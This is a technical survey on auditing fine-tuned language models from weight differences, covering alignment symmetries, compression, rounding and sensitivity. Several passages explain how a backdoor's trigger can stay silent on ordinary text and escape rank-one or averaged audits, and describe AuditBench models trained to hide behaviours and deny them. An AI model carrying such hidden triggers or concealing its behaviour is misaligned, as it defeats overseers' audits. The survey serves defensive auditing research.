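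Theus and colleagues trained small image transformers from different random starts on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small labeled pictures, and two six-layer GPT-2-style models on books. They compared alignment from the weights alone with two methods that use data. Activation matching pairs units that respond similarly to the same inputs. Learned matching starts from the weight-based match and adjusts it by training, so that the mixtures have a low loss. The barriers were:

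| Alignment | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Small GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, residual stream permuted only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, residual stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Weight matching removed most of the barrier in all three cases. Learned matching with rotations brought it to zero for the image models, but left a barrier of 0.41 for the GPT-2 models. The learned version kept nearly all the permutations that weight matching had found, and most of the improvement came from small corrections to the rotation of the residual stream. So the weights alone were enough to pair the units, but not to find the best rotation.

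Results for larger models are mixed. Tran and colleagues found no linear mode connectivity between whole models on ImageNet or on three large text datasets, even after trying many head orders and random starts. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, had more success by transforming both models instead of holding one fixed, and by training the transformations to lower the loss of mixtures of the two. They report barriers near zero for language models with 160 million parameters and small barriers for models with billions of parameters. A large image model kept more than 69% accuracy on ImageNet all along the path. At least some of the earlier failures may therefore have occurred because the search missed transformations that would have connected the models.

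In Zhang and colleagues' fusion experiments, matching the models more closely did little on its own to improve accuracy. Averaging two pretrained image transformers gave 7.60% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and rotating the heads first raised this to 10.22%, about the 10% expected from guessing. With a stronger merging method, which also compares activations, accuracy was 32.08% without the rotations and 32.50% with them.

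An auditor's task should be easier than any of these, because each unit or direction in a reordered or rotated fine-tune still has a near-identical counterpart in the base, while independently trained models may have no exact counterparts. But a low loss barrier is weak evidence that two models behave alike. The barrier is averaged over ordinary test data, on which a backdoored model and one without a backdoor can have almost the same loss.

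### Comparing products instead of factors

Invariants let an auditor compare models without searching for a transformation. The auditor can subtract the base model's W_QᵀW_K from the suspect's, and do the same with W_O W_V. Any change of basis within a head cancels in these products. For an adapter, the corresponding product is BA. For a ReLU unit, it is the outgoing weight times the incoming weight, so rescaling the weights from 2 and 1 to 200 and 0.01 leaves their product at 2.

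Maurya, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment*, show what goes wrong with the factors. Take two copies of a head, and in the second multiply the query matrix by c and divide the key matrix by c. The copies compute identical attention scores. But if someone averages the two query matrices and the two key matrices, the merged head's scores are too large by a factor of

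(1 + c)(1 + 1/c)/4,

which is about 2.8 for c = 9 and grows without limit. Maurya and colleagues therefore merge the products and use an SVD to split the result back into query and key matrices.

The change in the product also shows how a delta depends on the base. If fine-tuning adds ΔQ to the query matrix and ΔK to the key matrix, the product changes by

ΔQᵀW_K + W_QᵀΔK + ΔQᵀΔK.

The first two terms contain the base model's weights, so the same ΔQ can have a large effect on one head and almost none on another.

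In models with rotary position embeddings, W_QᵀW_K gives the score only for a token attending to itself. At other distances a rotation R comes between the factors, and two heads can agree on W_QᵀW_K while differing on W_QᵀRW_K, so the auditor has to compare the products at several distances. Rotating the residual stream by U also changes W_QᵀW_K, to U W_QᵀW_K Uᵀ. The singular values stay the same, but an auditor who compares only those can't tell which features of a token the head responds to.

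Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, uses such products to predict what a head does. Write G(n) for W_QᵀRW_K at distance n. The invariant ρ measures how much G changes with distance. It is the average of

‖G(n) − G(0)‖² / ‖G(0)‖²

over the distances 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the longest text the model accepts. If ρ is zero, the head's scores are the same at all the sampled distances, whatever the input.

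Bento compared ρ with a score for induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern by predicting "B" after "A B … A". Finding the earlier A depends more on content than on position, so these heads should have a low ρ. Bento found the induction heads in four models by running the models on repeated random sequences, but computed ρ without running the models. The rank correlation between ρ and the induction score was −0.74 in the smallest model, with 135 million parameters, and −0.59 in the largest, Mistral-7B. The ten strongest induction heads were among the lowest 7% of heads by ρ in the best case, TinyLlama-1.1B, and among the lowest 30% in Mistral-7B.

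The prediction narrows the search for the strongest induction heads but doesn't identify them. Mistral-7B has 1,024 heads, so the lowest 30% are about 300, and ten of those are the strongest induction heads. Bento describes ρ as a measure of capacity, not usage, since a head that can respond to position may not do so on a given input. ρ is also not a perfect invariant, because adding the same amount to all of a query's scores can change ρ but doesn't change the softmax output. The study examined each model separately and did not test whether a change in ρ between a base model and its fine-tune predicts a change in behavior.

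### Networks that ignore the order of units

Another approach is to train a second network that takes weights as input and is built so that the order of the units can't affect its output. A simple version applies the same function to each hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights and adds up the results. Reordering the units only reorders the terms of the sum, so the total stays the same. Practical versions repeat this over many layers and let information pass between parts of the network that share units.

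Kozyra and Bronstein built a reader of this kind, the Universal Weight Encoder, and tested it on 1,200 image transformers. These covered 100 architectures, each trained in 12 ways with different amounts of data and learning rates. The encoder predicted each model's losses on 20 groups of image classes, for clean, blurred and noisy pictures. For architectures it had not seen in training, it ranked the 12 versions with a Kendall's τ of 0.80, against 0.55 for the best earlier method. If there were no ties, it put about 90% of pairs in the right order, compared with about 77% for the earlier method. On architectures larger than any in its training set, its τ was 0.75.

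The design covers only reorderings, so a change of basis inside an attention head can alter the reader's prediction even though the model's function stays the same. The design also does not accept models with rotary embeddings, which rules out most current open language models. Ranking models by their losses is a much coarser task than finding out what one fine-tune learned.

### Differences that remain

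A search for the best alignment can miss it. Tran and colleagues measured how far their method fell short in models with four heads per layer, where there are only 24 possible orders to check. They retrained the first attention layer from different random starts, aligned the results, and compared the order their method chose with all the others. Its choice ranked between second and fifth by loss barrier on average, depending on the dataset and the type of position encoding. The difference in loss barrier between its choice and the best order was less than 5% of the difference between no alignment and the best order. With 32 heads, there are too many orders to check, and Tran and colleagues say there is generally no principled way to certify that a match is the best. A large delta after alignment may therefore come from a real change or a poor match.

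Even a perfect match does not remove data-dependent symmetries, which preserve the outputs only on some inputs. Suppose a matrix only receives multiples of (3, 1). Adding (100, −300) to one of its rows does not change its output, because 100 × 3 − 300 × 1 = 0. But for the input (1, 0), the same change adds 100 to the output. Maurya and colleagues have the same problem when they fit merged matrices to a small sample of data, because many matrices agree on the sample and differ elsewhere.

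One response is to compare effects instead of weights. In *From Parameter Rebasin to Functional Transfer Across Heterogeneous Transformers*, Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026) used this approach to try to give a larger image model the skills that a smaller one had gained from fine-tuning. They recorded how fine-tuning changed the output of each block of the small model, rotated these changes into the large model's coordinates, and solved for weight updates that would reproduce them. Rotating the small model's hidden coordinates changes its weight delta but not the aligned change in output. The large model's average accuracy on eight tasks rose from 73.9% to 84.5%, while two methods that moved the weight delta itself reached 75.6% and 77.1% with the same amount of data. But this approach requires running the fine-tuned model, and it measures effects only on the inputs used.

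Another response is to keep comparing weights but emphasize the directions that real data uses. When merging models, Maurya and colleagues weight each difference by how much the sample's activations vary along that direction. This makes sense for merging, but an auditor who measured deltas this way could miss a backdoor, because a rare trigger may act along a direction that hardly varies in ordinary data.

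## Behavioral changes spread over many weights

After an auditor undoes any reordering or rotation, most of the remaining delta comes from training. It usually consists of tiny changes to a large share of the weights, and almost none of these changes matters on its own.

### Why training moves so many weights

Training moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, which it finds from the gradient, a measure of how the loss changes as each weight increases. For one token, the gradient of a weight matrix is the outer product eaᵀ, where a is the matrix's input and e is the error signal, a vector that measures how the loss changes as each of the matrix's outputs rises. The entry in row i and column j is e_i times a_j. For example, if e = (1, −2) and a = (3, 1), the rows are (3, 1) and (−6, −2). An entry is zero only if e_i or a_j is zero, so one token is usually enough to change nearly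 every weight in the matrix.

Each training step adds up the outer products of many tokens, and the delta adds up the steps. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of weights receive a nonzero gradient at each step. Adam, the usual optimizer, evens out the changes further by dividing each weight's recent average gradient by the typical size of that gradient, so weights with small gradients can move about as far as weights with large ones. The typical distance per step is close to the learning rate, which the developer sets.

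### Small changes that add up

Suppose one output of a matrix depends on 4,096 inputs, each equal to 1 or −1, and fine-tuning moves each weight up or down by 0.001. If every change has the same sign as its input, each one adds 0.001 to the output, which rises by 4.096. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel, and the output typically moves by √4,096 × 0.001 = 0.064. The norm of the delta is 0.064 in both cases, because it doesn't depend on the signs of the entries. For n weights, the two effects differ by a factor of √n, so the gap is larger in wider models.

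Training tends to produce matching signs. Each row of eaᵀ is a multiple of the input a, so a gradient step changes each weight in a row in proportion to the input it multiplies. These changes move the output a lot on inputs that resemble a, but mostly cancel on an unrelated input, where about half the signs disagree. The same delta can therefore move an output by 4.096 on one prompt and by 0.064 on another.

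In *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, Gao and Gao (2026) show how much tiny weight changes can do together. They used reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own answers and rewards the good ones, to teach a model with 1.7 billion parameters to solve puzzles about liars and truth-tellers. A single training step with a learning rate of one millionth raised accuracy on 64 puzzles from 17% to 84%. If every weight had moved by one millionth, the norm of the delta would have been about 0.04. This result may exaggerate the usual speed of learning, since one version of the model took about 20 steps in a full training run to go from 12% to 79% on new puzzles.

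### Entries, layers and directions

A delta can be spread over entries, layers or singular directions, and one kind of spread doesn't imply another. The outer product above changes every entry of its matrix but has rank one, so it responds to only one direction of the input. Adding 0.001 to each diagonal entry of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix changes only one entry in 4,096, but the delta has full rank and equal strength in every direction. A LoRA adapter can change every layer and nearly every entry with a rank-one delta in each matrix.

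The number of changed entries also depends on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the residual streams of the base and fine-tuned models in the same way preserves the delta's singular values, but it generally turns a delta with few nonzero entries into one with many.

Strict rank poorly measures how widely a weight delta spreads over directions, because a little random noise gives almost any matrix full rank. Researchers often use an effective rank instead, which estimates how many directions have substantial strength.

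### Dropping and compressing deltas

If an effect is the sum of thousands of small changes, a model should still show it after many of them are removed. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, tested this with DARE ("drop and rescale"), which sets a fraction p of the delta's entries, chosen at random, to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p). In the example with matching signs, dropping 90% leaves about 410 changes of 0.01 each. They still move the output by 4.096 on average, with a typical error of about 0.19, but the delta's norm rises from 0.064 to about 0.20.

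Yu and colleagues prove that DARE preserves the average output of a single linear transformation. A whole network isn't linear, so they also tested language models on mathematics, programming and other tasks. Most models lost little performance when DARE removed 90% of the delta, and for a 70-billion-parameter model it could remove 99%. Larger models tolerated more removal, as expected, because random errors cancel better in longer sums. Without rescaling, removing just 30% or 40% made the results noticeably worse.

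DARE works only for small deltas. Entries from ordinary fine-tuning were usually within 0.002 of zero. After continued pretraining, which trains a model on a large amount of additional general text, they reached about 0.03 and DARE failed. *DeltaDQ* (2024) reports a similar limit for a related method, which could compress most deltas more than tenfold, but compressing them further often lost significant accuracy.

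*A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) argues that the entries to drop don't have to be chosen at random. For small changes, an entry's contribution to the change in loss is roughly the product of the entry and its gradient. The paper compares edits that depend on the sign of the entry with edits that depend on the sign of this product, and concludes that performance survives if the errors in the products are random. An auditor can't determine the signs of the products from the delta alone, because the gradients depend on the base model and the input.

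In *BitDelta*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) stored only the sign of every entry in each delta matrix and one common size per matrix, initially the average absolute value of its entries. They then adjusted the common sizes on generic web text to match the outputs of the original fine-tune. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, Llama 2 7B scored 13.57 and its chat version 22.74. The compressed chat version scored 18.27 with the initial sizes and 20.24 with the adjusted ones.

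Keeping only the strongest singular directions worked less well. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, storing 128 directions at 16 bits per number takes as much space as storing one sign per entry. With 128 directions, the model scored 17.82 on GSM8K, and 11.83 after adjustment. With 16 directions, it scored 7.13, below the base model. The changes from the chat fine-tune were therefore spread over many directions as well as many entries.

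So deltas that differ in most of their entries, or in the size of every entry, can produce nearly the same benchmark scores. These experiments measured ordinary skills, and a rare behavior such as a backdoor might not survive the same changes to the delta.

### Sparse updates and rounding

Reinforcement learning at first looked like an exception. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after this training and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights had not changed. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, only 6% to 15% were unchanged. The changes from reinforcement learning were still spread out in the other two senses. Nearly every matrix had a similar share of changed entries, and the deltas' average rank was more than 99% of the maximum.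 *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found a less even pattern in 7-billion-parameter models, with most updates in the middle layers.

Much of the apparent sparsity comes from bf16, the 16-bit number format in which most developers store and run language models. Neighboring bf16 values are further apart for larger numbers. Near 0.02, the gap is about 0.00012, so rounding to the nearest value discards any change smaller than about 0.00006. At a learning rate of one millionth, a weight of this size needs about 60 steps in the same direction before its stored value changes. Miahi and Belilovsky found that in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, about 99% of the bf16 weights stayed the same after each step.

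Training software usually keeps a more precise 32-bit master copy of the weights, where small updates accumulate. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated their training entirely in 32-bit numbers. The models performed just as well, but the deltas were no longer sparse.

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) think that rounding is only part of the explanation. Using a test designed for bf16, they found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, and 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. Most of the sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate. But they argue that training must also favor certain weights, because the master copy accumulates small updates. They compared pairs of runs from a set of five reinforcement-learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. Of the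 weights in one layer that changed in at least one run of a pair, 55% to 60% changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. Rotating the model's internal coordinates, without changing its function, removed this agreement. Rounding may still explain part of the agreement, because all five runs started with the same small weights, which cross a rounding boundary more easily than large ones.

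Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, report instead that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning changed a similar share of the weights. Such counts depend on the number format and on how small a difference the researcher counts as a change. A sparse delta is therefore weak evidence about how a developer trained a model, and weaker evidence that the model's behavior changed little.

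The changes that rounding discards can greatly affect performance. In one of Gao and Gao's runs on programming tasks, the bf16 copy scored 59.8% and the master copy scored 9.1%, although rounding changes a weight by at most about 0.4%. Rounding to the nearest value had held back the same weights in the same direction for many steps, so the small differences added up. The gap reached at least 12 points at some stage in five of the nine runs they checked.

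Gao and Gao then rounded each weight up or down at random, with the odds set so that the rounded value would equal the original weight on average, and computed the training loss on the rounded copy. Random rounding can move a weight twice as far as rounding to the nearest value, but the two copies stayed within 3 points of each other throughout 12 runs. As in the 4,096-weight example, the signs of the differences mattered more than their sizes.

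This also affects which file an auditor should examine. Gao and Gao converted one master copy to bf16 and to fp16, a 16-bit format with finer steps. The bf16 version scored 58.5% on the programming test, and the fp16 version scored 16.5%.

### An audit of two medical models

*Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026) examined the deltas of two medical models, MedGemma (a fine-tune of Gemma 3 4B) and HuatuoGPT-o1 (a fine-tune of Qwen2.5 7B). Fine-tuning had raised accuracy on 1,810 multiple-choice medical questions by 8.45 points for MedGemma and 4.53 points for HuatuoGPT-o1. The study added parts of each delta to its base model and measured how much of the gain each part recovered. Adding the deltas of all the attention and MLP matrices recovered nearly all of the gain for MedGemma and slightly more than the full gain for HuatuoGPT-o1.

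The deltas were spread over layers and directions. In HuatuoGPT-o1, the effective rank averaged about 478 for attention matrices and 1,522 for MLP matrices. The MLP matrices also held 87.4% of the parameters in question and 87.8% of the delta's squared norm. A good result for the MLP part could therefore simply reflect its size. To test this, the audit also added random parts of the same delta, matched to the MLP part either by number of parameters or by squared norm. It drew ten random parts for each comparison and averaged the results:

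| Part of the delta added to the base | Share of gain recovered, MedGemma | Share of gain recovered, HuatuoGPT-o1 |
|---|---|---|
| All attention and MLP matrices | 0.974 | 1.183 |
| MLP matrices only | 0.699 | 1.024 |
| Random part, same number of parameters | 0.814 | 1.115 |
| Random part, same squared norm | 0.563 | 1.098 |

For MedGemma, the MLP part did better than random parts of the same squared norm but worse than random parts with the same number of parameters. For HuatuoGPT-o1, both kinds of random part did slightly better than the MLP part. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* concludes that the medical gain is not specific to any one type of matrix.

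The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it appears from the table. In HuatuoGPT-o1, a random part with as many parameters as the MLP part must contain at least 86% of the MLP parameters, because there are few other parameters to choose from. The differences are also small. The gap of 0.091 between the MLP part and the random parts of equal parameter count corresponds to about seven questions out of 1,810.

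Another test removed the attention changes from the full delta, leaving only the MLP changes. By the paper's definitions, this should give the same model as adding the MLP changes to the base. For MedGemma, both tests gave 0.699. For HuatuoGPT-o1, removing the attention changes gave 0.756, compared with 1.024 in the table, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The audit still shows that a large component can recover most of a gain without being the special location of the skill. It tested only large groups of matrices, so it can't rule out a smaller location inside the MLP or attention matrices.

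### Evidence for concentration

Other experiments have recovered a behavior from a small part of a delta. AuditBench contains 56 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have known behaviors. They cover 14 hidden behaviors, such as deferring too readily to users, and were then trained not to confess to them. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tests rank-one truncation on these models. This method takes the SVD of each matrix's delta, keeps only the component with the largest singular value, and adds it to the base model. The auditor then questions the truncated model, so the method is not weight-only.

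Truncation did substantially better than earlier auditing methods on models trained on synthetic documents describing the behavior, but little better than the baseline on models trained on conversations demonstrating it. It may have worked on the first group because the strongest direction carries the behavior, while weaker ones carry the effects of training against confessing. Training does not guarantee this separation, and the conversation-trained models may mix the two.

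AuditBench also suits truncation because its models are LoRA fine-tunes, whose deltas already have low rank, and each model has one main behavior to find. By contrast, the Llama 2 chat model had learned many things through full fine-tuning, and it lost its gains in mathematics when Liu and colleagues kept only 16 directions.

A small share of the weight changes can also produce much of an effect. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to judge whether it knows the answer to a question. They used an evolution strategy, which repeatedly adds random noise to all the weights and moves the model toward the versions that score best. They measured the result with d′, which is zero when the model's judgments are unrelated to whether its answers are correct. Training raised d′ from 0.20 to 0.93. When they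 added only the largest 10% of the weight changes to the original model, d′ rose to 0.75, about three quarters of the full gain. The smallest half of the changes added almost nothing.

This is less concentrated than it sounds, since a tenth of the model is about 150 million weights. If the changes followed a bell curve, which is plausible for a method that adds up random noise, the largest tenth would contain about 44% of the delta's squared norm and the smallest half about 7%. The result also doesn't show that only the largest changes could produce the effect. DARE preserves most of an ordinary fine-tune's performance while keeping a random tenth of the delta's entries.

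In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copied the weights of single attention heads or single MLP neurons from an instruction-tuned model into its base. They measured how far each copy moved the base model's internal state toward a direction associated with following instructions. The most promising sources were in the early layers, while heads in the middle layers seemed to collect and pass on what the early ones produced. This is evidence of partial localization at a much finer scale than in the medical audit. But the score measures an internal state, and calculating it requires running the models on chosen prompts.

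### How one delta can be both spread out and concentrated

A made-up delta can match both sets of findings. A rank-one change to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, with every entry either 0.001 or −0.001, has a norm of 4.096 and a single direction, whose strength is also 4.096. Random noise with entries of the same typical size has the same norm, but its strength is divided among thousands of directions, and the strongest has a strength of only about 0.13. The sum of the two has full rank and changes many millions of entries, none of which stands out. Yet the planted direction is about 32 times as strong as any direction of the noise, so rank-one truncation keeps almost all of the planted change and removes almost all of the noise.

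The same delta also survives DARE. Dropping 90% of the entries and rescaling the rest leaves the planted direction at about 4.1 and raises the strongest direction of the noise to about 0.56. The planted direction involves every entry, so almost any large random sample of entries is enough to reconstruct it. Real fine-tunes that teach many skills probably contain many directions of comparable strength, which would explain why the chat model tolerated the loss of individual sizes but not of directions.

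Reproducing a behavior with one part of a delta also doesn't prove that the other parts don't contribute to it. The largest tenth of the entries may be enough to produce the behavior, and so may a random tenth. To claim that a behavior is in one place, an auditor has to show that comparable parts of the delta fail to produce it and that removing the part in question removes the behavior.

The strongest direction may also be unrelated to the behavior an auditor is looking for. Suppose the made-up delta also contains a backdoor whose direction has a strength of 0.2. Before DARE drops any entries, the noise is 0.13, so the backdoor stands out. Truncating the delta to rank one deletes the backdoor, and the truncated model would seem clean. DARE raises the noise to 0.56, and the auditor can no longer see the backdoor in the singular values, although the model may still respond to the trigger.

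## Why the size of a delta is a poor guide to the change in behavior

The norm of a delta measures how far training moved the weights. The change in the outputs also depends on the delta's direction, the base model's weights and the input. For small deltas, a standard approximation shows how these factors combine.

### The effect of a small change

Write f(θ) for a language model's logits on one input, the scores that softmax turns into next-token probabilities. The Jacobian J is a matrix that records how fast each logit changes as each weight increases, with one row per logit and one column per weight. For a small delta,

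f(θ + Δθ) − f(θ) ≈ JΔθ.

If a model has 7 billion weights and 50,000 possible tokens, the Jacobian J of its next-token outputs with respect to its weights has only 50,000 rows. So on any one input, nearly all independent directions in weight space have no first-order effect on those outputs.

The usual measure of change for probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(p_old/p_new) over outputs drawn from the old model. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, so it has a minimum at Δθ = 0. The first-order term vanishes at a minimum, which leaves a quadratic one:

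KL ≈ ½ΔθᵀFΔθ.

The Fisher matrix F is the average of ggᵀ over many outputs sampled from the model on many inputs, where g is the gradient of an output's log-probability with respect to the weights. So ΔθᵀFΔθ is the average of (g·Δθ)², which an auditor can estimate without running the suspect model.

A step of length r along an eigenvector of F with eigenvalue λ gives a divergence of ½λr². For example, a model with two weights might output w1x1 + w2x2 plus random noise with variance 1, where x1 is always 10 or −10, x2 is always 0.01 or −0.01, and the signs are random. F then has eigenvalues 100 and 0.0001, one for each weight, and the formula is exact for this model. Changing w1 by 0.1 gives a divergence of ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5. Changing w2 by 10 gives ½ × 0.0001 × 10² = 0.005. The second delta is 100 times as large as the first but produces one hundredth of the divergence.

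Sensitivities vary far more than this in real models. In *Not How Many, But Which*, Sehanobish and Lovering (2026) estimated the diagonal entries of a matrix closely related to F for LoRA adapters on a 3-billion-parameter model. This matrix uses gradients on training examples instead of on outputs drawn from the model. The entries ranged over about ten orders of magnitude. The eigenvalues of such a matrix spread at least as widely as its diagonal entries, so two steps of equal length could differ in their approximate effect by a factor of ten billion. Along a continuous symmetry, such as rescaling a ReLU unit, the eigenvalue of F is exactly zero.

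The effect also depends on the model's original probabilities. For a choice between two tokens with probabilities p and 1 − p, the divergence is about ½p(1 − p)δ², where δ is the change in the difference between their logits. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the tokens are equally likely and about 0.001 when one has a probability of 99.9%. The same change in logits therefore produces a divergence about 250 times smaller in the second case.

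### Where the approximation fails

The approximation treats the model as almost linear in its weights, but weights multiply each other. If the output is b·a·x, with b = 0 and a = 1, raising a to 3 alone has no effect, and raising b to 1 alone adds x. The first-order formula therefore predicts that doing both adds x, but the output rises to 3x. LoRA training also starts with B at zero, and as Sehanobish and Lovering point out, changes to A have no effect until B moves away from zero.

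ReLU units cause a different error. When a unit is off on every available input, its derivative is zero, so the formula predicts no effect from a change of any size, even one large enough to switch the unit on.

Several changes can also have a joint effect that no pair of them has. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) identified four critical neurons in each of two small Llama models and masked them in every combination. Masking a neuron has the same effect as setting its outgoing weights to zero. Masking one, two or three of the neurons did only mild damage, but masking all four raised perplexity by up to five or six orders of magnitude.

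The quadratic formula can't reproduce this. For four changes, it gives a combined effect equal to the sum of the effects of the six pairs, minus twice the sum of the four single effects. The combined effect can't exceed the sum for the pairs, so six mild pair effects can't add up to a collapse. An auditor who tested parts of a delta one or two at a time could miss such a combination.

### Changes that are silent on ordinary text

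The Fisher matrix is an average over inputs, so a delta can have a small average effect and still change behavior completely on rare inputs. The simplest example is a rank-one change to one matrix, ΔW = σuvᵀ, where u and v have length 1. For an input vector a,

ΔW·a = σ(v·a)u.

The norm of this delta is σ. If a is orthogonal to v, the output doesn't change at all, however large σ is.

Suppose σ is 100, ordinary text has a component of 0.001 along v, and a rare phrase has a component of 2. The delta moves the matrix's output by 0.1 on ordinary text and by 200 on the rare phrase. If one input in a million contains the phrase, the average squared change is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. A harmless delta that moves every output by about 0.22 has the same average. An auditor who averages over 10,000 random inputs has a 99% chance of drawing none with the phrase, and would then estimate 0.01 instead of 0.05.

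A nonlinear unit can keep a weight change from having any effect on ordinary text, even if ordinary inputs aren't orthogonal to v. In this example, a unit that computes ReLU(v·a − 1) outputs 0 on the ordinary text and 1 on the rare phrase, so an attacker can make its outgoing weights arbitrarily large without affecting the ordinary text.

Most fine-tunes aren't silent on the inputs they are meant for. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, trained LoRA adapters for 17 tasks and 9 behaviors on 18 language models. They wrote z for a matrix's input vector and μ for its average over inputs of the same task, and split the adapter's contribution into two parts:

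ΔW·z = ΔW·μ + ΔW·(z − μ).

The first part is the same for every input and made up 89% of the average squared size of what the adapters added. When Gröger and colleagues replaced each adapter's output with this constant vector, the models kept 85% of their gains on the tasks. Removing the constant part instead left 61% of the gains, so either part could produce most of the improvement alone. For arbitrary rules that a model can learn only from the fine-tuning data, such as a letter cipher, the constant part kept 74% of the gains and the input-specific part kept 26%.

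An auditor who runs a typical fine-tune on its intended task should therefore see a change on almost every input. These measurements don't show what the same adapters do to unrelated text. They also don't cover backdoors, whose designers want the effect to depend on the input.

### Size and behavior in experiments

Sehanobish and Lovering compared deltas of similar size that changed different weights. They froze A at random values, trained a limited number of entries in B, and left the other entries of B at zero. In one version they chose the entries at random, and in another they chose those with large or consistent gradients on a few examples. With 50,000 trainable entries and reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter model scored as follows on a set of mathematics problems:

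| Entries trained | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 53.6% |
| Random entries of B | 55.2% |
| Entries of B with consistent gradients | 74.8% |
| All of A and B | 74.6% |

They then tracked the norm of the trained entries against the change in the 25 most likely next tokens, averaged over the text of 100 problems. Random entries moved about as far as the chosen ones, but training them hardly changed the predictions. The norm of B is a fair proxy for the norm of the delta here, because multiplying by a fixed random A scales most matrices by roughly the same factor.

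The proposed explanation is that reinforcement learning gives noisy gradients, which mostly cancel over many steps except at a few entries. Supervised fine-tuning gives steadier gradients, and the choice of entries mattered much less there. A 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 53.0% to 61.6% on a set of benchmarks with random entries, and to 61.9% with chosen ones.

The most sensitive entries don't reliably change the most. Sehanobish and Lovering compared the 10,000 entries with the highest sensitivity scores with random entries in trained adapters. The average squared change of the high-scoring entries was 0.24 to 0.46 times that of the random entries after supervised fine-tuning, and 1.35 to 2.05 times after reinforcement learning. An auditor who doesn't know the training method therefore can't assume either way whether the largest changes are in the most sensitive entries.

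*RL's Razor* tested whether the size of a delta predicts forgetting, the loss of old skills when a model learns new ones. In a small experiment, a three-layer network first learned to sort pictures of digits and of clothes, and then trained further only on digits. The researchers measured how much accuracy it lost on clothes and fitted a curve to each possible predictor. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for:

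| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from the base model on the new task | 0.96 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted norm | 0.58 |
| Weight change, largest singular value | 0.58 |
| Change in hidden activations, L2 distance | 0.55 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |

Some large deltas caused no forgetting, and some small ones caused a lot. The Fisher-weighted norm used inputs from the old task, so it should have predicted forgetting better than the other weight measures if the local approximation held. It only tied with the largest singular value. Fine-tuning may have moved the weights too far for the approximation to hold.

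KL divergence predicted forgetting best, but an auditor has to run both models to compute it. Its advantage also shrinks in larger models. In the language-model experiments of *RL's Razor*, its R² was 0.71. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.27 for a linear fit.

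The same problem appears in models with 120 billion parameters. In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) fine-tuned two versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron-3.5, one stored in bf16 and one in mixed precision, mostly 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. The norm of the delta, divided by the norm of the weights it changed, was 3.1×10⁻⁵ for the bf16 version and 3.5×10⁻⁵ for the mixed-precision version. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests how well models complete tasks on a command line, the bf16 version gained 8.4 points and the mixed-precision version gained 1.2.

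This comparison is weaker than it looks. The two fine-tunes changed partly different sets of matrices, and the gain of 8.4 points is calculated from the base score that NVIDIA reported. Sandha and colleagues measured a higher base score, which would cut the gain to 5.8 points. On two other coding benchmarks, the version with the smaller Terminal-Bench gain improved slightly more.

In a second, more controlled comparison in the same paper, Sandha and colleagues trained two adapters for the bf16 model on the same data in the same order. Training for the first adapter computed the loss on the rounded weights and imitated the arithmetic of the software that would run the model, while training for the second did neither. When each adapter was merged into the base weights, rounding to bf16 removed about two thirds of the update's norm. Both merged models had a relative weight change of 3.1×10⁻⁵,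 and the angle between the surviving change and the trained update was the same in both. The first scored 69.1 on Terminal-Bench and the second 63.5, compared with 63.3 for the base model in the same tests. Each adapter's score is an average of four runs on 89 tasks, and the gap between the two corresponds to five tasks.

### Super weights

In some models, changing a single weight is enough to ruin the output. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one weight of Llama-7B to zero. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211, and average accuracy on a set of benchmarks fell from 70.1% to 35.1%. They then restored this "super weight" and set 7,000 other unusually large weights to zero, some of them larger than the super weight. Perplexity rose only to 6.08, even though this delta changed 7,000 times as many entries.

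The super weight is in the down-projection of an early layer. It multiplies a hidden unit with an unusually large value and writes the result to one coordinate of the residual stream, where the result stays the same size through the later layers for any prompt. The derivative of a matrix's output with respect to one of its weights is the input that weight multiplies, so an extreme input makes the model very sensitive to the weight. This sensitivity comes from the base model's activations and can't be read from the delta. When Yu and colleagues removed the super weight but restored the large value by hand, the models recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must have other effects too.

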